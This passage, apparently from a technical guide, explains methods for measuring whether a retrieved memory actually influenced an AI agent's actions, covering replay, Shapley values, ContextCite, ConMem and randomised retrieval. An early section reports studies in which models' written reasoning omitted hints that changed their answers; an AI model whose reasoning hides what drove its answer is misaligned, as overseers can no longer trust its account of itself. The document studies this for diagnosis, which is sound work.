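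The results show that a few matching words can decide which source a model names. The paper also concludes that a citation that moves was never evidence of where the answer came from. That goes slightly too far, since the model might have used the altered passage the second time. Citations that don't move aren't necessarily faithful either, because the test detects only one kind of failure.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning discloses what affected the answer, researchers add a hint to a question, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports this test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The rate was 35.5% for the least acknowledged of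 the six types of hint. Earlier tests had found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Like a hint, a retrieved memory is text in the context that may push the model towards an answer. Models may mention real memories at a different rate, since researchers haven't planted them to mislead. But even the best model in Young's test failed to mention about one in ten of the hints that influenced its answers, so a developer can't conclude that a memory had no effect just because the model didn't mention it.

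In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. They ran models on real users' prompts, picked out odd behavior, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's two inputs from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` left the arithmetic unchanged but reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the original names had misled the model. With models that reason before answering, the researchers found many behaviors whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

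Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions of which edits would change the model's behavior. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior but almost never connected them. One tool's output made the connection explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. These tools only read internal activity, whereas *How Do LLMs Cite?* describes an experimental method that alters it and checks whether the citations change.

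### Confounding in pooled logs

If single traces don't settle the matter, a team may be tempted to compare thousands of them. Suppose it divides 200 runs by whether the context contained a certain memory:

| | With the memory | Without the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 36 of 90 succeed (40%) | 3 of 10 succeed (30%) |
| Easy tasks | 9 of 10 succeed (90%) | 72 of 90 succeed (80%) |
| All tasks | 45 of 100 succeed (45%) | 75 of 100 succeed (75%) |

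At each difficulty, runs with the memory succeed more often than runs without it. In the totals in the bottom row, they succeed far less often, because 90% of the runs with the memory were on hard tasks, compared with 10% of the runs without it. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Difficulty is a confounder here because it affects both whether the memory appears and whether the run succeeds.

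The team can correct for difficulty by giving hard and easy tasks equal weight:

$$\frac{40\% + 90\%}{2} = 65\% \qquad \frac{30\% + 80\%}{2} = 55\%$$

After the correction, the memory is associated with a gain of 10 percentage points instead of a loss of 30. This still doesn't prove that the memory had any influence, because two of the four groups contain only ten runs, and the runs may differ in other ways, such as which users started them.

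In Lee and colleagues' tests, agents opened past runs in 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% of attempts at hard ones. A log that pools easy and hard tasks could therefore make opening a past run look harmful. The researchers instead compared each attempt by the WikiTrace agent with an agent that had the same lessons but couldn't open past runs. WikiTrace's lead was larger in attempts where it opened a past run, by 1.8 points on easy tasks and 4.1 on hard ones. They caution that the WikiTrace agent chose when to open a run, so the two groups of attempts still differed in other ways.

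Difficulty was measured by how often the agent solved a task without memory. This is a sensible measure because the memory being tested can't affect it. The number of steps in a run would be a poor measure, since a useful memory may shorten the run and make a hard task look easy.

Confounding can also make a memory look more useful than it is. A search tends to find a close match when the agent has seen many similar tasks, and those may be routine tasks it handles well anyway. A team can avoid these problems by randomly choosing which runs receive the memory.

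### When retrieval logs are enough

Many practical questions don't require proof of influence.

In the original deployment failure, the log shows that context assembly dropped M4, which is a good reason to fix that step. The team doesn't need to prove that M4 would have prevented the failure, but it should rerun the task after the repair because the model may not use M4.

If an agent retrieves one customer's private record while answering another customer, the retrieval itself violates access control, whether or not the record changed the reply. A log of what each context contained is the right evidence of this violation, and an influence test would add little.

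Suppose someone claims that an agent rejected a loan application because of an old note about the applicant. If the note doesn't appear in a complete record of the model's inputs, covering every call and any text the provider added, it can't have influenced the decision directly. To rule out indirect influence, an investigator also has to check whether the note affected the decision through summaries, plans or earlier actions, or by displacing another record from the search results.

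Logging retrieved memories that had no influence can be an advantage for security. A payment agent could require a person's approval whenever its context contains a memory from an untrusted source. This rule would stop some harmless payments, but the software can apply it before any money moves, without knowing whether the memory influenced the request.

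## Measuring influence by removing, replacing or randomising memories

Measuring a memory's influence requires a second set of runs, with the same model in the same situation but without the memory. A developer can produce these runs by replaying a recorded step without the memory, or by randomising which memories a live agent receives.

### The effect of one memory

Let $C$ be the full context of a model call, including memory $m$. The effect of $m$ on action $a$ is

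$$\Delta = P(a \mid C) - P(a \mid C \text{ without } m)$$

To estimate it, a developer restores the recorded call, runs it many times as it was and many times with $m$ deleted, and counts how often the model requests $a$ in each set. Suppose the model requests a dry run in 90 of 100 replays with M1 in the context and in 80 of 100 without it. The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and its standard error is

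$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.05$$

The true effect is probably within two standard errors of the estimate, so between 0 and 0.20. M1 seems to make a dry run more likely, but 200 model calls are barely enough to rule out no effect. Halving the standard error would take four times as many replays. In tests of many memories, about one in 20 of those with no effect will appear to have one by chance.

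Detecting a large effect takes far fewer replays. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting memory drift in agents, uses three pairs of replays for each suspect memory and takes a majority vote. In the dry run example above, the majority result would be "dry run" both with and without M1 about 87% of the time, so a developer would usually miss the effect. If M1 raised the rate from 5% to 95%, three pairs would nearly always reveal the effect.

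The developer also has to decide what counts as the same action. In *DriftGuard*, a language model reads each replay, picks out the first tool call or other executable decision, and converts it into a structured record, so a reply that explains the dry run in different words still counts as the same action.

### What a trace must contain for replay

| What to record | Why replay needs it |
|---|---|
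| The full request, including instructions, messages and tool descriptions | The model works from all of it, so a missing part changes both sets of replays |
| The exact model version | A newer version may act differently with or without the memory |
| Settings, such as temperature, token limits, reasoning effort and any random seed | They change how often the model chooses each action |
| Tool results | Later steps depend on them |
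| The state of the environment, such as files, databases and open sessions | A replay that continues past one call has to act on something |

To replay one model call, a developer needs only the first three, because the request already contains the earlier tool results. If the replay also repeats the memory search, the developer must restore the store and its index and reproduce the ranking, which is difficult.

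Continuing the run is harder. Suppose the model, without M1, skips the dry run and requests the real deployment. The trace has no result for a deployment at that point, so the developer must either run the tool or simulate it. A replay should never reach the live system, because 100 replays could trigger 100 deployments. *DriftGuard* starts both versions in each pair from the same restored checkpoint, tool state and snapshot of the environment.

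If M1 influenced the agent's behaviour through a plan that the model wrote many steps earlier, the developer has to start the replay before that plan and let the model write a new one without M1.

Even an unchanged replay may give a different result. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) had a model grade the same 50 answers 20 times at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove most randomness. The measured accuracy still ranged from 0.30 to 0.38, and over 2,000 calls the provider reported seven different server configurations. A developer should therefore replay the unchanged step several times first, then alternate between the original and altered versions so that a change on the provider's side affects both.

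### What takes the memory's place

Deleting M1 from the prompt and deleting it from the memory store are different experiments. In the original deployment example, if a developer deletes M1 from the store and repeats the search, M2 takes its place and reaches the model. A change in the action could then come from losing M1 or from gaining M2. Deleting M1 from the prompt avoids adding M2 but shortens the context.

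Behnam and Wang always fill the gap with the next-ranked record, so they measure what M1 adds over its replacement. This comparison suits a team deciding which memories to return. For an incident report, deleting the text from the prompt usually addresses the question more directly. *DriftGuard* instead rewrites the suspect memory to remove the harmful part and discards any pair in which the rewriting also changed the legitimate task.

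A developer can also swap in a wrong memory. Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, used this method on video models to separate two quantities. Memory benefit is how much better a model does with the correct memory than with no memory content. Memory specificity is how much of that gain depends on the memory being the right one. If $S$ is the model's score, the share of the benefit that survives with a substitute memory $v$ is

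$$\rho(v) = \frac{S(v) - S_{\text{none}}}{S(\text{correct}) - S_{\text{none}}}$$

The effect of replacing a memory varied widely between models. WorldMem, which generates scenes from the game Minecraft, kept 94.1% of the benefit of memory when it received a memory of the wrong place from the same journey, and 43.7% when the memory came from a different journey and landscape. SAM 2, which tracks objects through a video, fell from a score of 0.926 to 0.182 when it received the memory of another object. Removing WorldMem's memory would have shown that memory helped, but not that the exact place hardly mattered.

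These models read memories as internal numbers, so the percentages don't apply to language agents. The same distinction could explain why some agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests did worse without lessons but about as well with garbled lessons as with intact ones.

Replacement is particularly useful for facts. If M4 gives the staging address as db2, a developer can change it to db7 and replay the step. If the deployment command changes to db7 too, the model took the address from M4. If it still contains db2, the model must have another source, perhaps an earlier message. A few replays are enough, because the model is very unlikely to produce db7 by chance.

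### Duplicates and partners

Removing one memory at a time (leave-one-out) fails when two memories contain the same information. Suppose the store holds M1 and a second note, "Rehearse each deployment first". With both notes in the context, the model does a dry run with probability 0.9. With either one alone, the probability is still 0.9, and with neither it drops to 0.2. Each single removal shows an effect of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, although the two notes together raise the probability by 0.7.

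Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, solve this by adding the memories one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. For a set $N$ of $n$ memories, where $v(S)$ is the probability of the action with only the memories in $S$ present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

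Two notes can be added in only two orders. Whichever note comes first raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and the second adds nothing. Each note's average contribution is therefore (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35, and the two contributions add up to the full increase of 0.7.

In the opposite case, two memories are useful only together. Behnam and Wang give the example of a question about the total hours a user spent gaming, which requires adding figures from several conversations. One record, which reported 10 hours on a single game, lowered the answer's score by about 0.26 because the model tended to report a partial figure as the total. Across their questions of this kind, correctness stayed near 0.2 until the search had returned every necessary record, then jumped to 0.73.

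| | Duplicates | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| With one only | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| With neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Effect of removing one | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two columns. A developer who sees only "0.35 each" can't tell whether deleting one note would be harmless or would lose the whole effect. A team should keep the results for each combination, because they are more informative than the final scores.

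Shapley values can also make each memory in a harmful group look only mildly harmful. *MeClear* (2026) proves that if $r$ interchangeable memories together lower an agent's score by $\Delta$, leave-one-out gives each of them zero and the Shapley value gives each $-\Delta/r$. If a store holds ten copies of a wrong address, each copy is assigned a tenth of the drop in score. Deleting one copy would not raise the score, because the other nine would still have the same effect.

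Shapley values also require many more replays. With ten memories and 100 replays per context, leave-one-out needs 11 contexts, or 1,100 replays. An exact Shapley calculation needs all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, or 102,400 replays, so researchers usually sample some of the orders instead. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses these values to decide which texts to keep in a context, concludes that leave-one-out is less accurate but reasonable when computing power is short. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case with redundant agents rather than memories, in which leave-one-out reduced one role's contribution from 3.0 to zero.

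### Fitting a simple model to random removals

*ContextCite* (2024) introduced a cheaper way to estimate how much each part of a context contributes. *AttriBoT* (2024), which develops faster approximations of leave-one-out, explains the procedure:

1. Divide the context into sources, such as sentences or memory records.
2. Make a number of altered contexts, each with a random selection of sources removed.
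3. For each altered context, compute how probable the model's original response would be. This takes one pass through the model, with no new text to generate.
4. Fit a simple equation that predicts this probability from which sources were present.

If $p$ is the probability of the original response and $z_j$ is 1 when source $j$ is present and 0 when it isn't, the equation is

$$\log \frac{p}{1 - p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

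The weight $w_j$ is the score for source $j$. The fitting method, Lasso, sets small weights to zero, which reflects an assumption that a typical statement depends on only a few sources. *ContextCite* checked this assumption on 1,000 news articles and 1,000 factual questions with Llama-3-8B. It counted a source as relevant to a statement if removing that source changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. Few sources were relevant, so a small number of random removals was enough for a good fit.

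Random removals handle duplicates better than leave-one-out because some of the altered contexts lack both copies. In the two-note example, an ordinary fit to the four possible contexts gives each note a weight of 1.79. But the equation adds the weights, so it can't represent a second copy contributing nothing. It predicts a dry run with probability 0.38 when both notes are absent, but the true probability is 0.2.

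The method scores one exact response, but a model can request the same dry run in many wordings, so the probability of the recorded text may fall while the probability of the action stays the same. Scoring only the part of the output that contains the tool call reduces this problem. The developer also needs the model's probability for a given text, which a hosted service may not provide. *AttriBoT* reduces the computation by using a smaller model as a stand-in, but in its experiments smaller stand-ins gave scores less faithful to the original model.

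Much of the later work computes Shapley values instead of fitting weights. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) lists several examples. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) value the source documents behind a summary and save time by grouping them into clusters. RepoShapley (2026) does the same for the code files a programming model reads, and MemLens (2026) gives each memory a Shapley value and uses it to decide which ones to keep. Behnam and Wang point out that a text that never reached the context can't be removed from it, so these methods, like *ContextCite*, can't score a memory that the search missed.

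### Paired responses in ConMem

Replay tests a memory after the agent has used it. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test before the agent saves the memory. In its example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague. A careless system records that the user is vegetarian and, three weeks later, refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's birthday.

For each proposed memory, a model writes three test requests. The memory should help with one and be irrelevant to another. The third contains a change, such as a different person or time, that would make the memory misleading. The system answers each request twice, once with the memory and once without. A judge picks the better response in each pair without being shown which one used the memory. A separate auditor, which is shown this, decides whether the memory changed the response and whether the change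 was useful, unnecessary or risky.

Each request then adds to or subtracts from a score. For example, a useful memory adds 1 point on the relevant request, while a risky effect on the third request subtracts 1.5. The system saves the memory if the average is positive and rejects it if the average is negative. If the average is zero, another model decides after reading the conversation, the memory and the responses. The procedure takes 14 model calls per memory, or 15 with the tie-break.

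The test set contains 1,079 proposed memories that real users had marked as worth storing or not, with synthetic conversations built around them. *ConMem* agreed with the users in 75.16% of cases. That is only slightly better than storing everything, which would have scored 72.2%. *ConMem* kept 89% of the memories that users wanted but rejected only 39% of the ones they didn't. MemoryBank, an older method, rejected 70% of the unwanted memories but also discarded a third of the wanted ones.

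The most informative result for measuring influence came from removing the auditor. Accuracy fell to 55.05% because every difference in quality between two responses was then counted as an effect of the memory. With only one response on each side, many of those differences were ordinary variation. The auditor filters them out, but it relies on a model's judgement of what caused a change, which can be wrong. Repeating each response 20 times would separate the memory's effect from chance more directly, but would take much more computation.

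The tie-break model was right in 81.91% of its 199 cases, which implies that the score was right in about 74% of the cases it decided. The tie-break model may be more accurate, or its cases may have been easier. Running it on every case would be an easy way to compare it with the score.

### Memory that changes an action and memory that guides it

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) tested robot controllers on tasks that require memory. In one task, a robot picks up a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. By then all the candidate trays are empty, so the camera image doesn't show which tray the block came from.

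The researchers paused the robot partway through the task and replaced its stored history. In some runs, they put the same history back to check that the replacement itself did no harm. In others, they inserted the history of a run in which the block had come from a different tray.

| Controller | Success with its own history | Success with the opposite history |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeVLA++ | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
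| Mem-0 (unrelated to the company Mem0) | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The fall to zero shows that the controllers relied on their memories. When given the opposite history, each controller headed for the tray indicated by that false history in all 48 runs. In a separate test on Mem-0, far fewer runs headed for that tray when the history was erased, so the effect came from the content of the false history and not just from the disruption. The 48 runs are not fully independent, since they came from 24 pairs of histories for BridgeVLA++ and 12 for Mem-0.

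Those results concern where the robot ended up. The researchers also examined single decisions, which is where the distinction in their title comes from. They built pairs of histories that call for different choices but end in exactly the same situation, including the image, arm position and instruction. They ran the controller once with each history, using the same random seed, and compared its next actions with what each history called for. Memory changes an action if the two actions differ, and guides it if each action is right for its own history.

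On the block-returning task, Mem-0's action changed in all 64 pairs, and 72.9% of its choices were correct. But it chose correctly for both histories under all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. On a task that involves swapping two blocks, the action changed in all 24 pairs, but only because the arm took a slightly different path to the same tray. Since its choice never changed within a pair, it was right for one of the two histories each time, and 50% of its choices were correct.

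A developer can run the same test on a language agent. The developer prepares two versions of the deployment step that differ only in the address M4 gives, db2 in one and db5 in the other, and replays each several times. If the commands differ only in an optional flag and all go to db2, M4 changes the action without guiding it. If every command goes to the address in its own version of M4, the memory guides the action. Removing M4 and checking whether the command changes would not distinguish these cases.

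As a control, the researchers also varied parts of the history that shouldn't matter, such as the route the arm had taken, and found almost the same share of correct choices, 75.3% and 75.7%. The deployment agent should have a similar control, in which M4 is reworded but the address stays the same. If rewording changes the commands as much as a new address does, the agent is reacting to the wording rather than the address.

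The method carries over to language agents much better than the numerical results do. The researchers replaced a controller's whole stored history, whereas a language agent usually receives a few text records among many other instructions. They also chose tasks in which only memory could supply the answer. A language agent can often find the same fact in a file or an earlier message, so swapping one record may have a weaker effect. A robot's path is also a list of continuous numbers, so almost any change in memory alters it slightly, while a tool call may stay the same.

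Results from the simulator didn't fully carry over to a physical robot, where a retrained version of Mem-0 chose the right target in 6 of 32 runs on one task and 8 of 32 on another. Changing the random seed moved the arm's joints about nine times as much as changing the memory did. Ordinary variation between a language agent's replies can also exceed a memory's effect, which is another reason to replay the unchanged step first.

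### Randomising retrieval

A team may want to know which memories help across thousands of runs, without replaying each one. Ordinary logs can't show this, both because task difficulty and retrieval are confounded and because most searches return the same records every time for the same query and store. If the agent always receives M1 when it deploys something, a log of 1,000 deployments contains none without M1. The same log may contain no deployments with M2. Collecting more logs of the same kind would never supply the missing cases.

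When memories are always retrieved together, logs also can't show which one deserves the credit. An irrelevant record gains credit because the search keeps returning it alongside a useful one. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* cites a 2026 system, RoMeRL, whose developers call this the memory-reward trap.

Behnam and Wang express the problem as a product. For a query $q$, the effect of having memory $m$ in the store is

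$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \text{ is retrieved} \mid q) \times U_R(m \mid q)$$

where $U_R$ is the effect of having it in the context. If the search never returns $m$, the first factor is zero, and so is the product, however useful the memory would have been. An estimate of zero can therefore mean that a memory is useless or that nobody has ever tested it.

Annotators had marked the memories needed for each answer in LongMemEval and LoCoMo. A test on both datasets randomly deleted memories from the store and repeated the search, which still never returned 54% of the needed memories on LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo.

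In one case, the question was which streaming service a user had started using most recently, and the answer was Disney+. A memory that mentioned a Disney+ trial ranked 23rd out of 458, but the context had room for only six. The model received the same context in all 90 rounds of random deletions, so the estimated effect was 0.000 with a standard error of 0.000. A developer could easily mistake this for precise evidence that the memory was worthless.

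Causal Memory Policy, Behnam and Wang's solution, randomises the retrieval itself. The search fills four of the six places by rank, and the software fills the other two at random from a pool of about 32 memories. Over 90 runs, each memory in the pool appears at random five or six times. After six random appearances, the Disney+ memory had an estimated effect of +0.704 on an answer score that runs from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.329.

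The estimate depends on knowing how likely each memory was to appear. Let $Y_t$ be the outcome of run $t$, let $Z_t$ be 1 if the context contained the memory and 0 otherwise, and let $e_t$ be the probability that it would. The inverse-probability estimate is

$$\hat{U}_R = \frac{\sum_t Z_t Y_t / e_t}{\sum_t Z_t / e_t} - \frac{\sum_t (1 - Z_t) Y_t / (1 - e_t)}{\sum_t (1 - Z_t) / (1 - e_t)}$$

The formula weights each run in inverse proportion to how likely it was. If a memory had only a 10% chance of appearing on easy tasks, each easy run that contained it counts as ten. For the earlier table of hard and easy tasks, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives the same 10-point gain as the manual correction. If the software had drawn the memory at random with those probabilities, the gain would be an estimate of the memory's effect and not just an association. In Behnam and Wang's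 design, each memory has the same probability in every run, so the formula reduces to the difference between two averages.

The trace therefore needs a few additional attributes. Suppose the deployment agent fills two places by rank and one at random:

```
search memory
    returned by rank         M3, M1
    drawn at random          M2
    selection probability    M2 0.5, M4 0.5
```

The software should log the probabilities at the time of the draw, because a developer may be unable to work them out once the pool or the rules have changed. The log must include the probabilities for records that were not drawn. The outcome has to be in the trace or joined to it later. The trace should also show whether the drawn record remained after context assembly. If the draw picks M4 and the software then drops it for its length, the run measures the effect of returning M4, not of showing it to the model.

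The formula fails when a probability is 0 or 1. One memory about newborn twins ranked third out of 494, so the search returned it in all 90 runs. Behnam and Wang also tried withholding such memories at random, but this barely improved the estimates overall.

### What randomising cost

Putting random memories in the context means leaving out better-ranked ones. On 30 questions from LongMemEval, the average answer score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.223 without random memories to 0.197 with them. The score went down on 10 questions, up on 14 and stayed the same on 6. The average loss of 0.026 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), but with so few questions, a true loss of nearly 0.10 is also possible. The average fell because of two questions that had already been answered well with the ordinary search.

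Behnam and Wang found that randomising retrieval gave moderately better estimates of a memory's influence than randomly deleting memories from the store. They measured how often a needed memory received a higher estimate than an unneeded one, where 50% is chance. Randomised retrieval scored 66% and random deletions scored 54%. On LoCoMo, the score was 78% when they estimated a memory's effect on one specific question, compared with 58% when they averaged over all the questions in a conversation. Most memories matter to very few questions, so averaging hides their effects. The estimates for one set of questions also barely predicted which memories would help with others, so a team can't safely use them to decide what to delete.

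This experiment differs most from a real agent in how the pool was chosen. Behnam and Wang deliberately included the needed memories, along with the 20 highest-ranked others and 10 chosen at random. A live system has no record of which memories are needed, and the three practical selection rules they tried found almost none of them. Drawing from the whole store doesn't solve the problem either, because in a store of 487 memories, 64% were never randomly drawn.

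Live randomisation has risks that an average score may not capture. If M1 is the only thing that makes the agent rehearse its deployments, withholding it in half of all runs could cause real failures. A team can exempt safety rules from the draw and randomise only on tasks where a poor answer is easy to correct. The usual filters must still apply to the draw, or it could put one customer's memory into another customer's conversation.

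### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Risk in live use | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one memory and replay | 200 model calls for 100 replays on each side | None if the tools are simulated | Would this action have been less likely without this memory? |
| Replace the memory's content | Often a few replays | None if the tools are simulated | Did the action follow this particular fact? |
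| Shapley values | Up to 1,024 contexts for ten memories, fewer with sampling | None if the tools are simulated | How should several memories share the credit? |
| Random removals with a fitted equation | One pass per altered context, but needs the model's probabilities | None | Which parts of the context support this response? |
| *ConMem* | 14 or 15 model calls per memory | None during the test, though a wrong verdict stores a bad memory or loses a good one | Is this memory likely to help or harm future replies? |
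| Two histories with the same present | A few replays, plus the work of building matched histories | None in simulation | Does the agent choose what its memory calls for? |
| Randomised retrieval | Few or no additional model calls, but many runs | Some users get worse answers | Which memories help with a given kind of query? |

For a single incident, a developer can save work by first removing all the retrieved memories at once. If the faulty action becomes much rarer, the developer can put back half of them, see whether it returns, and keep halving the group. Finding one responsible memory among ten takes about four rounds. If duplicates are responsible, the action returns whichever half is put back, and the developer should then test the similar records as a group. If removing all the memories makes no difference, they had no measurable combined effect, although two of them may have had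 opposite effects that cancelled each other out.

Replay can also test a diagnosis made by reading a trace. MemTrace relies on a model's judgement that correcting one operation would have fixed the answer. When the suspected fault is a single record, a developer can correct its text in the logged request and replay the last model call. If the answer is still wrong, the record was at most part of the problem.
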